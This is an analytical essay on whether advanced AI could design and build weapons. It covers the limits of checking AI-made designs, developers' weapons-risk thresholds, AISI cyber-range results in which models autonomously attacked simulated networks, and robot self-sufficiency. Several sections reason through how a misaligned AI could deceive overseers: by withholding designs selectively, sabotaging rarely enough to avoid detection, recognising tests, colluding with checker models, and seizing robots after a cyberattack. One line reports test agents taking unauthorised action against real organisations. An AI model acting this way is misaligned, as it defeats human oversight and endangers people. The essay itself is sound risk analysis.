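In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI said the results without formal proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Mathematicians can rely on a formal result almost as soon as they have read the statement and run the checker. The other results need a specialist to check them, and if each manuscript took a month, 200 would take one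 person more than 16 years. Even in mathematics, where checking works best, an AI can produce unchecked results much faster than people can check them.

Engineers can use formal proofs for some parts of a weapon, particularly its software and digital circuits. For example, they can prove that a control program never sends a launch command unless two switches are closed. But the proof is about a mathematical description of the program and the switches, so it doesn't rule out a failure caused by corrosion in a real switch. Engineers also have to state each requirement exactly. "Never fire at a friendly aircraft" is hard to write in a formal language because a radar signal is the weapon's only evidence of whose aircraft it is.

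A flaw in the rest of the weapon may appear only in use. The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which it had hardly ever fired with a live warhead, partly to save money. The torpedo ran too deep. Crews who corrected the depth found that the magnetic detonator was unreliable, and when they turned that off, the contact detonator often failed on a direct hit. Each fault had hidden the next, and the Navy needed almost two years of war to fix them all, even though the designers were competent and wanted the torpedo to work. In 2026, a Houthi militia in Yemen reportedly asked Claude to help work out why a guided rocket launch had failed (NDTV Profit, *Threat Actors Tried Using Claude AI To Make Bioweapons*).

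Test results give only limited assurance. If $n$ independent tests produce no failures, engineers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

so 60 successful firings show that the rate is probably below 5%. To show that it is below one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 firings, which is affordable for rifle cartridges but not for large missiles.

The formula also works only if the tests resemble real use, and a dishonest designer could make sure they don't. From 2009, Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly during it. Regulators approved the cars for years, until American researchers measured the exhaust on the road and found far more pollution than in the laboratory. The inspectors knew as much about engines as the people deceiving them, but inspectors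 checking a superintelligence's design would know less than the superintelligence.

People could ask other AI systems to look for flaws in a design. If each of five checkers misses a given flaw 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all five miss it only 0.24% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five may miss it as often as one does. Drexler expects competing systems to expose one another's errors, and thinks they could conspire to deceive people only under unusual and fragile conditions. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced systems to find ways to cooperate against their operators. Developers can make the checkers more independent by training them separately and preventing them from communicating, though the checkers would probably still learn from much of the same published material.

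Checking also works better if people can reject whatever they don't understand. They could ask for a heavier missile made from familiar parts, with a written reason for every component, and turn down any design that has unexplained features. They would give up some of what a superintelligence could offer, but there would be less room for a hidden flaw. It is hard to say whether a weapon that human engineers fully understand could still be far ahead of its rivals. It probably could if the improvement came from a simple idea that people had missed, but probably not if it came from thousands of small interactions between parts.

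### What a misaligned system would gain from sharing

A misaligned system would have several reasons to hand over good designs. The designs would earn money for its owner, who might spend some of it on more computers for the system. They would also build trust, and people who trusted the system might give it access to laboratories, secret data or military networks. Its owner could also come to depend on it. An air force, for example, couldn't easily switch the system off if its engineers couldn't repair its fighters without the system's help.

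Sharing a weapon design could also be risky for such a system. People could use the weapon against it or the data centres it runs on. Engineers with a complete plan could refuse to build the weapon, or learn enough from the plan to no longer need the system. A system that needed a weapon for its own purposes might therefore keep the design to itself, or direct people's work without showing them the whole plan.

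A misaligned system would presumably share its designs selectively. It might freely provide designs for medicines, chips and factory machinery, which would make it richer and more useful, but be vague about anything that would help people shut it down. Its owner couldn't infer much from what was missing, because an honest system also fails at some tasks, and a person who can't solve a problem has no easy way to tell whether the AI can't solve it either.

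Sabotaging the designs would be risky for a misaligned system. If inspectors had a 5% chance of finding the flaw in any one sabotaged design, a system that sabotaged 50 would have a 92% chance of discovery. It would do better to make nearly all of its designs sound, so a good record is weak evidence of good aims. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a system is misaligned, and then receive 50 excellent designs from it. If a patient misaligned system would have produced the same designs as an aligned one, they should still put the chance at 10%.

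Testing the system as well as its designs might help, but the system may notice that it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suspecting a test doesn't imply bad aims, since a well-behaved system could also recognise one.

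### Who can get such help now

For now, developers largely decide who can get an AI's help with weapons. The main developers set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and a model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries below follow the 2025 versions of their frameworks.

| Developer | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help to people with basic technical training | CB-2: significant help to expert-backed teams, with possible harm far beyond past catastrophes |
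| OpenAI | High: meaningful help to novices | Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process with no human intervention |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1: help to actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm (also covers nuclear and radiological weapons) | No separate level |

Of these, only OpenAI's Critical level explicitly covers a system making the weapon itself. The others are about advice to people. Anthropic revised its definition of CB-2 in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. Zvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new definition covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, not other ways it might contribute.

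Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached, with some uncertainty. The company came to the same conclusion for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, and in November it found that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. OpenAI has applied its High safeguards to leading models since July 2025, at first as a precaution. Google reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level set below the threshold.

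The November decision rested partly on an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours on two research scenarios. According to results quoted in Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model. The equivalent estimate for reports made with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. At eight hours a day, 15 days is 120 hours, so Mythos 5.2 made the work about 7.5 times faster. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were. Zvi agrees with the decision on CB-2 but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have changed it.

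Anthropic offers the underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which blocks most biology research tasks and passes the request to a less capable model. Organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut blocks on harmless questions by about 85% in August but kept virology and toxicology off limits.

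Safeguards help only when they are running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic found that, for eleven months, its biological filters had not covered exchanges with its contractors.

It is also hard to tell whom to refuse. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites captopril, a blood-pressure medicine that scientists developed from a component of snake venom, and warns that sophisticated users can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. In September 2026 the company described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. It banned the scientists but said it couldn't "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

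The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons don't cover conventional arms. The same Anthropic report lists six cases of people using Claude to write software for weapons such as missiles, armed drones and bombs, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026). None of the cases involved Fable or the Mythos models.

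## Which weapons need no factory?

A program that attacks computers needs no factory because the finished code is the weapon, whereas missile software does nothing until somebody builds the missile. Its owner can make a thousand copies for almost nothing, and the hardware it runs on already exists, much of it belonging to the enemy. Cyberattacks are therefore where a superintelligence would need the least human labor, and also where tests of current AI systems provide the most evidence.

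### From idea to attack

The six stages of development look very different for a cyber weapon. The basic science is how computers and networks behave, and much of it is in manuals and published code. In the design stage, the developer looks for a flaw in the target's software and writes a program to exploit it, which is also the prototype. Testing means running the program against a copy of the target, where a failure destroys nothing and the developer can try hundreds of versions side by side. Production means copying the program. Most of the work is thinking, so by Amdahl's law faster thinking could speed up development many times over.

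Some physical bottlenecks remain. The AI needs a data centre with chips and electricity, and it often gets better results with more computing power. At the fielding stage, the weapon also has to reach its target, and human attackers may wait months for an opening. If an operation takes 100 days and 20 of them are spent waiting for access, an AI that thinks instantly can make it at most five times faster.

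Unfamiliar systems are a further obstacle. An AI can download and study common office software, but not an enemy's air-defence network. It would need a stolen copy or have to learn on the live system, where one mistake could alert the defenders. Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2009. Although it was entirely software, its makers tested it on real centrifuges of the same type, according to press reports.

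### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates it would take people 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

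AISI gave the model access to the network at the start. The range had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI couldn't say how it would do against a well-defended one.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved Cooling Tower before. It simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The earlier version had got stuck among the range's ordinary office computers, before it reached the industrial equipment.

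A small gain in reliability can make a large difference to a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would finish in 30% of attempts with a success rate of 96.3% per step, and in 60% with a rate of 98.4%:

$$0.963^{32} \approx 0.30 \qquad 0.984^{32} \approx 0.60$$

Real steps vary in difficulty, so these rates are only illustrative. Ten attempts are also too few to show that the newer version was twice as good at The Last Ones, though its success at Cooling Tower suggests a real improvement.

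To measure the trend, AISI uses a larger set of short, separate tasks to estimate a time horizon like METR's, but requires 80% success instead of 50%. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The first rate would multiply the horizon by 2.8 in a year, and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

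These doubling times are all uncertain. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks are no longer hard enough to find its limit. AISI also capped the amount of text a model could process on each task, which makes results comparable over time but understates what the models can do.

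### A network with no planted way in

AISI had put weaknesses in the older ranges for the models to find. Zero Energy, a newer range, has stronger security and no deliberate way in. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

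Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

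The models also did something close to research. AISI gave them a goal but no method, and its staff saw them form hypotheses, design experiments, and build or repair their own tools. This is relevant to the problem of unfamiliar systems because the models learned about the network by experimenting on it. The range had automatic protection software but no security team to notice an intruder, so the models could experiment freely.

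Several other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error started the models further inside the network than intended. One of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons. The network was also small and had none of the cloud services that most companies use. The 12 successes in a row show that GPT-6.2 Astra is consistent on this one network, but they are much weaker evidence of how many real networks it could break into.

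The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI considers its results "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities. AISI and the warnings about easy conditions could both be right, because a model can be better than its test score and still fail against defenders who respond.

### What counts as critical

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating, Critical, before AISI published these results. OpenAI's safety framework treats a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also counts as Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from beginning to end. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, names Astra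 as the first model at this level. OpenAI had first treated a model as High, the level below, only in February.

The rating rests on automated tests and on assessments by experts, who saw the model find and use new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, is more cautious. It agrees that attackers could use the model to put real systems at risk, but adds that the model's successes "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." The model scored 52% on tasks that involve avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It improved much more at finding flaws, where its score rose from 85% to 100%.

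"Hardened" evidently covers a wide range of targets. A browser can be hard to attack by commercial standards and still be easier to attack than a military command network, so OpenAI and Irregular may disagree less than they seem to. The lack of progress on avoiding detection probably matters more in war, because a serious enemy would have people watching its networks.

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and AISI also took unauthorised action against real outside organisations.

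### Networks that nobody can reach online

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger considers cyberattack the most plausible way for a very capable AI to outperform people in war. But he doubts it could leave an enemy defenceless, which fits his wider view that war limits what even a perfect intelligence can achieve. States already protect their critical systems from human hackers, and the same measures would hamper an AI. One such measure is air gapping, which means keeping a computer physically disconnected from outside networks, and he says an AI would have no reliable way around it.

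Isolating a computer usually involves physical security as well as disconnecting it from networks. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes American facilities for highly classified work, with thick concrete walls, armed guards, and zones where staff may not bring a phone, a USB drive or even a fitness tracker. To get a program into such a place, somebody has to carry it in or betray the people who guard it. Stuxnet still reached the isolated Iranian plant, most likely on a device that somebody plugged in. That is consistent with Weisiger's word "reliable", since an attacker might succeed once after long preparation but couldn't count on reaching every isolated system on the day a war began.

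Even a software weapon may need a person at the last step. A state could use its spies. A misaligned system would have to pay or trick someone, so it would again be directing a person, with the usual risk that the helper notices what is going on.

Isolation can also make the defender's own systems less useful. A radar that can't send its picture to the missile batteries isn't much use, and a drone needs a link to its operator unless it can fly and fight on its own. Armed forces can isolate their most important systems, such as those that control nuclear weapons, more easily than the ones their troops use every hour.

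### How long the damage lasts

Weisiger argues from history that cyberattacks have been damaging but have never disabled a whole society, even in the Ukraine war, where Russia had strong reason to use its full capabilities. That war is only one case, and Ukraine was unusually well prepared. It had dealt with Russian hackers for years, and foreign technology companies helped defend its networks. Still, if a major power's cyberattacks could decide a war, we would expect to have seen some sign of it there.

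Many of the effects of cyberattacks wear off because the hardware survives. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Engineers restored it within about six hours by going to the substations and closing the switches by hand. A missile that destroyed the transformers would have done damage lasting months. Stuxnet did break machinery, but it disabled only about 1,000 centrifuges, and Iran soon replaced them.

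A cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026 also had limited effects. The department lost some of its online services, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that regular benefit and pension payments continued as normal. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. The government hasn't said who was responsible or what they wanted, so the attackers may not have been trying to do as much damage as they could.

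Cyber weapons also go out of date quickly. After an attack, defenders can study it and fix the flaw it used, and the same program may then not work anywhere. An attacker therefore has a reason to save its best programs for an important occasion, but the target may fix the flaw in the meantime without knowing that anyone had found it. A superintelligence could find new flaws faster and replace the ones it lost, at least until the target had few left.

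### When defenders use the same systems

Finding software flaws is just as useful to people who want to fix them. In 2025, OpenAI was already testing Aardvark, a tool that searches code for flaws and proposes fixes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. When Astra found two previously unknown flaws during an evaluation, OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers.

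A simple model shows how this might affect the balance. Suppose a program has $F$ flaws. An attacker finds each one with probability $a$, and the defender independently finds and fixes each one with probability $d$. The attacker can then use

$$F \times a \times (1-d)$$

of them on average. With 100 flaws and both sides at 10%, the attacker has 9 to choose from. At 50% it has 25. But if both reach 90%, the number falls back to 9, and at 99% it is only about 1. Equal progress would help attackers at first and defenders later. If both sides use the same AI they will tend to find the same flaws, which makes things better still for a defender who looks first. (One flaw may be all an attacker needs, of course.)

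In the model, everyone installs the repairs. On machines without them, an attacker at 99% still has 99 flaws to choose from. After the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days and to disconnect old systems they can't update or monitor, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. He acknowledged that none of his advice was new, so many organisations evidently find it hard to follow.

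Armed forces may find it harder to fix their software, because their equipment is scattered and they have to be sure that a change doesn't break anything. In February 1991, a timing error in the software of an American Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia caused it to miss an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 soldiers. Programmers had already written the correction, but it didn't reach the base until the day after the attack. An AI could have written it sooner, but someone would still have had to deliver it.

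Developers can give defenders a head start by restricting who uses the strongest models. OpenAI first offered Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more people doing defensive work. The head start may be short. AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models had 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A gap of 4 to 7 months might give a software company enough time to repair its main products, but not a power company enough time to replace control equipment it expected to use for 20 years.

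### Are human hackers a good guide?

Weisiger's evidence comes from human attackers, and a superintelligence might differ from them too much for that evidence to be a good guide. Skilled hackers are scarce, and they have to choose a few targets and study each one. An AI could run a copy of itself for every target. At $168 a run, attacking 10,000 networks as easy as Zero Energy would cost about $1.7 million, roughly the price of one cruise missile. This leaves out the cost of developing the model and assumes that somebody has already got the AI inside all 10,000 networks. But it suggests that the amount of skilled labour available to attackers could soon depend on how many computers they have.

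Specialists' forecasts have also gone out of date quickly. AISI expected Zero Energy to last beyond 2026, and Engadget reports that the NCSC advises treating any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Weisiger published his essay in November 2025, but his argument about isolated networks doesn't depend on how good the hackers were, so it holds up better than his argument from Ukraine.

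Attacking everything at once might also make temporary damage last much longer. Ukrainian engineers could restore the power in 2015 because only one part of the country had lost it and they could drive to the substations. If the whole country's electricity, telephones and fuel pumps failed together, repair crews would be short of the power, communications and fuel they needed to fix any of them. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published by the US Marine Corps University, describes a hypothetical war between two AI systems that makes nearly all advanced technology unusable within hours and sends humanity back to the seventeenth century. This scenario is extreme, because the attack would have to reach isolated machines as well as connected ones, and leave people unable to restore any of them from backups or run them by hand.

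So far, AI seems to have made real attacks cheaper and more frequent without creating new kinds of attack. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC learned of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may be due to victims looking harder for signs of AI. IBTimes UK reports that recent attacks exploited old weaknesses, and that the tools' only advantages over an ordinary hacker were speed, persistence and low cost. These attackers used systems far short of superintelligence, so their results don't show what a much more capable system could do against a military network.

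A superintelligence working for a state could make good use of even a brief cyberattack. Disabling an enemy's radar for an hour might be enough if the state's aircraft were already on the way. A misaligned system would have no air force to follow up its attack. It could steal money or secrets and cause a great deal of disruption, but its victims would eventually repair their computers or switch them off, unless it used the time to gain control of robots or factories that could do physical work for it.

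## When could machines build weapons without human hands?

Most weapons are physical objects, so an AI that made them without people would need machines to do the laboratory and factory work, and more machines to supply and repair those. As of 2026, AI systems already plan and run experiments in a few laboratories, and companies sell tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. But people still load the laboratory equipment, and most of the robots do little useful work.

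### Laboratories that run their own experiments

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the AI model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston to look for a cheaper way to make a standard test protein outside living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that GPT-5 chose which mixtures of ingredients to try, and a program rejected any plan the robots couldn't carry out. The robots mixed the ingredients, kept them warm and measured the protein. GPT-5 then studied the results and planned the next round. After six rounds in six months, a gram of the protein cost $422, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

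The paper is unclear about how many mixtures the robots tested. It gives 29,527 in one place and 36,000 in another, and its counts for the six rounds add up to 28,008. Any of these is far more than a team would normally attempt by hand.

People still did much of the work in this "autonomous lab". Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared the cell extract, bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, and loaded and unloaded the machines. When early results varied too much, they reformulated some ingredients so that the robots could dispense them accurately. The $422 figure comes from reactions that people ran by hand in small tubes. In the plates that the robots used for most of the search, the same mixture made about a tenth as much protein, probably because it got less oxygen.

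It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Performance jumped in the fourth round, after the researchers had given GPT-5 internet access and a paper by the previous record-holders, but they had also switched to better DNA and cell extract. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers only one protein and one production system, and that the work still needed experienced operators. On the other hand, only two of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed over the six rounds had fundamental flaws. The team chose not to let it write the robots' instructions, so we don't know whether it could have.

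Other laboratories divide the work similarly. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an AI system generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, and robots tested some of them. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that people still did some physical tasks and set the limits of the research. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that work around the clock on subjects from batteries to cancer treatments. Students can restart a program remotely, but someone has to deal with a broken tube in person.

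Robotic laboratories can be very fast when each experiment is small. One built by researchers at North Carolina State and Brown universities ran 120 experiments on light-emitting crystals in 12 hours, or one every six minutes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*. The article also describes an essay in *Science* by Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State on how algorithms now propose new materials faster than laboratories can test them. Amdahl's law would lead us to expect this bottleneck. Connecting an AI to robots speeds up the testing too, but so far only for experiments that fit in a droplet or a small well.

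### What humanoid robots do now

Laboratory robots do a narrow range of tasks. To replace factory workers, mechanics and electricians, an AI would need machines that can do many different jobs. Humanoid robots are the most obvious candidates because most workplaces were designed for human bodies.

Counterpoint Research estimates that manufacturers shipped over 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 and will ship more than 50,000 for the year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*. The firm's figure for 2025 was about 16,000, according to Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*, so output is roughly tripling. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites one estimate of 19,100 for the half-year and another of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Liao (2026), in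 *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, quotes the head of a Chinese industry body who puts the half-year figure above 40,000. The estimates may differ partly because of how they define humanoids. The largest maker, Agibot, also sells wheeled models, which its rival Unitree says aren't humanoids.

Few of these robots work in factories. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown: 33.6% are for entertainment, 27% for research and for recording movements to train other robots, 19% for guiding visitors, 12.8% for manufacturing (about 2,800 robots in half a year), and 4.9% for logistics. Smart Analytics Global, which counted 19,100 robots, puts industrial and commercial uses together at over 70%. But An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*, which reports that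 figure, adds that the number doing economically valuable work is still fairly small.

In one of the longer factory trials, humanoid robots from Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over 11 months, according to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026*. The work took 1,250 robot hours, which is a respectable 72 parts an hour but an average of less than four hours of work a day.

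Today's highly automated factories mostly use simpler machines bolted to the floor. The Japanese company Fanuc has a plant where robots build other robots, reportedly for weeks at a time with nobody present, though other firms still supply its materials. In their conversation about self-sufficient AI, Cotra and Lee say that people in such places are usually left with tasks like carrying parts to the robots, unloading trucks, and repairing broken machines. Lee thinks companies will often automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because a robot that could do the last few tasks would cost more than the person.

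### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra considers AI systems self-sufficient if they could keep running and increasing their numbers after a plague killed everyone. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. Lee puts the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is about fifty years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

They disagree first about whether today's robots are limited by their bodies or by the AI that controls them. Lee points out that the human hand has many touch sensors and can move precisely in many directions. Picking up something fragile is harder for a robot than dancing, because it requires exactly the right force. Collier, their interviewer, adds an argument she attributes to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that engineers can't train an AI on what a hand feels because they don't yet have the sensors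 to record it. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars use lasers to make up for inferior cameras.

Cotra thinks robots' brains are the larger problem. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly, as it did for self-driving cars. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, agrees with her in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He notes that amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. People have also used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. These examples show that a good enough mind can do a lot with poor hands, though it may work slowly. Lee partly accepts this, saying that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, perhaps once the world's machines had been fitted with bigger knobs.

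He is more worried about reliability and repair. A human body can work for decades, while a robot might need a new elbow motor after a week. If each repair cost $1,000, weekly breakdowns would cost $52,000 a year, more than many manual workers earn. A robot that worked three shifts might still be worth the money, but only if someone was there to replace the motor.

Lee's outlook comes partly from watching simpler machines. Six years before the conversation, he wrote that Starship's small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well and needed no breakthrough. Starship has since grown a lot, but its robots are still far from everywhere, and he suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits held them back. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

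Lee is less pessimistic about scale than his median suggests. He thinks going from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years. Even starting from 10,000 robots, their number would have to double every 7 to 18 months. Most of his fifty years must therefore be spent waiting for a good enough prototype, or for other things a self-sufficient system needs, such as the skills to run a chip factory.

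Lee says he would expect self-sufficiency sooner if the number of humanoid robots rose quickly and they became cheaper and easier to repair. A tripling of shipments in a year is therefore some evidence against his view, but shipment figures don't show how often the robots break. Cotra says she would become more doubtful if general-purpose robot control stagnated over the next few years, or if automation stopped spreading through the industries that AI depends on.

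Cotra also proposes weaker milestones, which she thinks may matter more for policy. These are based on how many people AI still needs and whether they must be experts. She guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, from miners to chip engineers. She would like researchers to study the whole supply chain and track the number each year. Once it fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI trying to take over could get by with a small group of coerced or willing people. If the number started at 20 million and halved every year, it would take about 14 years to reach 1,000.

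### Robots that build robots

Forethought's Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third stage, which they call nanotechnology, very small machines do the building, and output can grow faster because small things generally copy themselves faster than large ones. They expect the industrial explosion to start later than an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first, because a company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to build millions of robots.

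The most recent doubling in the number of robots worldwide took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways that the first doublings in the second stage would take about a year each.

The first estimate uses the value of factories. American manufacturers have about $2 of physical capital for every $1 of value they add in a year, so if everything they added were new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Cheap, capable AI might shorten this by a factor of two to four, though new factories would take time to build. The second estimate uses wages. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night as well as the best workers might be worth six times as much, or $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one to two years because someone would have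 to build all the new factories in a hurry, then shorten it to about a year because AI would reduce the cost of design and management.

Neither calculation is precise, and the dollar value of a factory's output is a poor guide to whether the factory can reproduce itself. A plant that makes $1 billion of biscuits a year makes none of the equipment needed to build a second plant.

Starting from 10,000 robots, it takes ten doublings to reach about 10 million:

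$$10{,}000 \times 2^{10} = 10{,}240{,}000$$

| Target | Doublings | One a year | One every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 100 million | 13.3 | 13 years | 27 years |
| 1 billion | 16.6 | 17 years | 33 years |

The doubling time matters much more than the starting number. Having 80,000 robots at the start would save only three doublings. Shipments are now tripling, which is faster than the growth in either column, but robot makers can grow quickly while they are small by buying motors, batteries and factory space from much larger industries. That gets harder as they become a large industry themselves.

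Lee's point about reliability also affects this arithmetic. Suppose each robot, together with its share of the factories, builds $b$ new robots a year and lasts $L$ years on average. The number of robots $N$ then changes according to

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \left(b - \frac{1}{L}\right)N$$

If $b$ is 1 and the robots last ten years, their number doubles about every nine months. If they last two years, doubling takes about 17 months. If they last one year, they build just enough robots to replace those that wear out, so their number never grows.

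Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become easier to make. They guess, based on past cost reductions in other industries, that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. They think the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days. The fruit fly example shows only that doubling this fast is physically possible. Fruit flies only make more fruit flies, and nobody knows how to build something that copies itself that quickly and can also make a jet engine.

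### Binder's machine economy

Binder's model covers far more of the economy. It uses tables that the US government compiles from surveys of what businesses buy. The latest detailed tables cover 402 industries in 2017. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes the electricity and ore it uses, and companion tables record each industry's equipment and buildings. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this way of modelling an economy in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict American steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

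An economy without human workers could, in principle, use everything it makes to build more of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. In a simplified form, the condition is

$$x = Ax + (g + \delta)Kx$$

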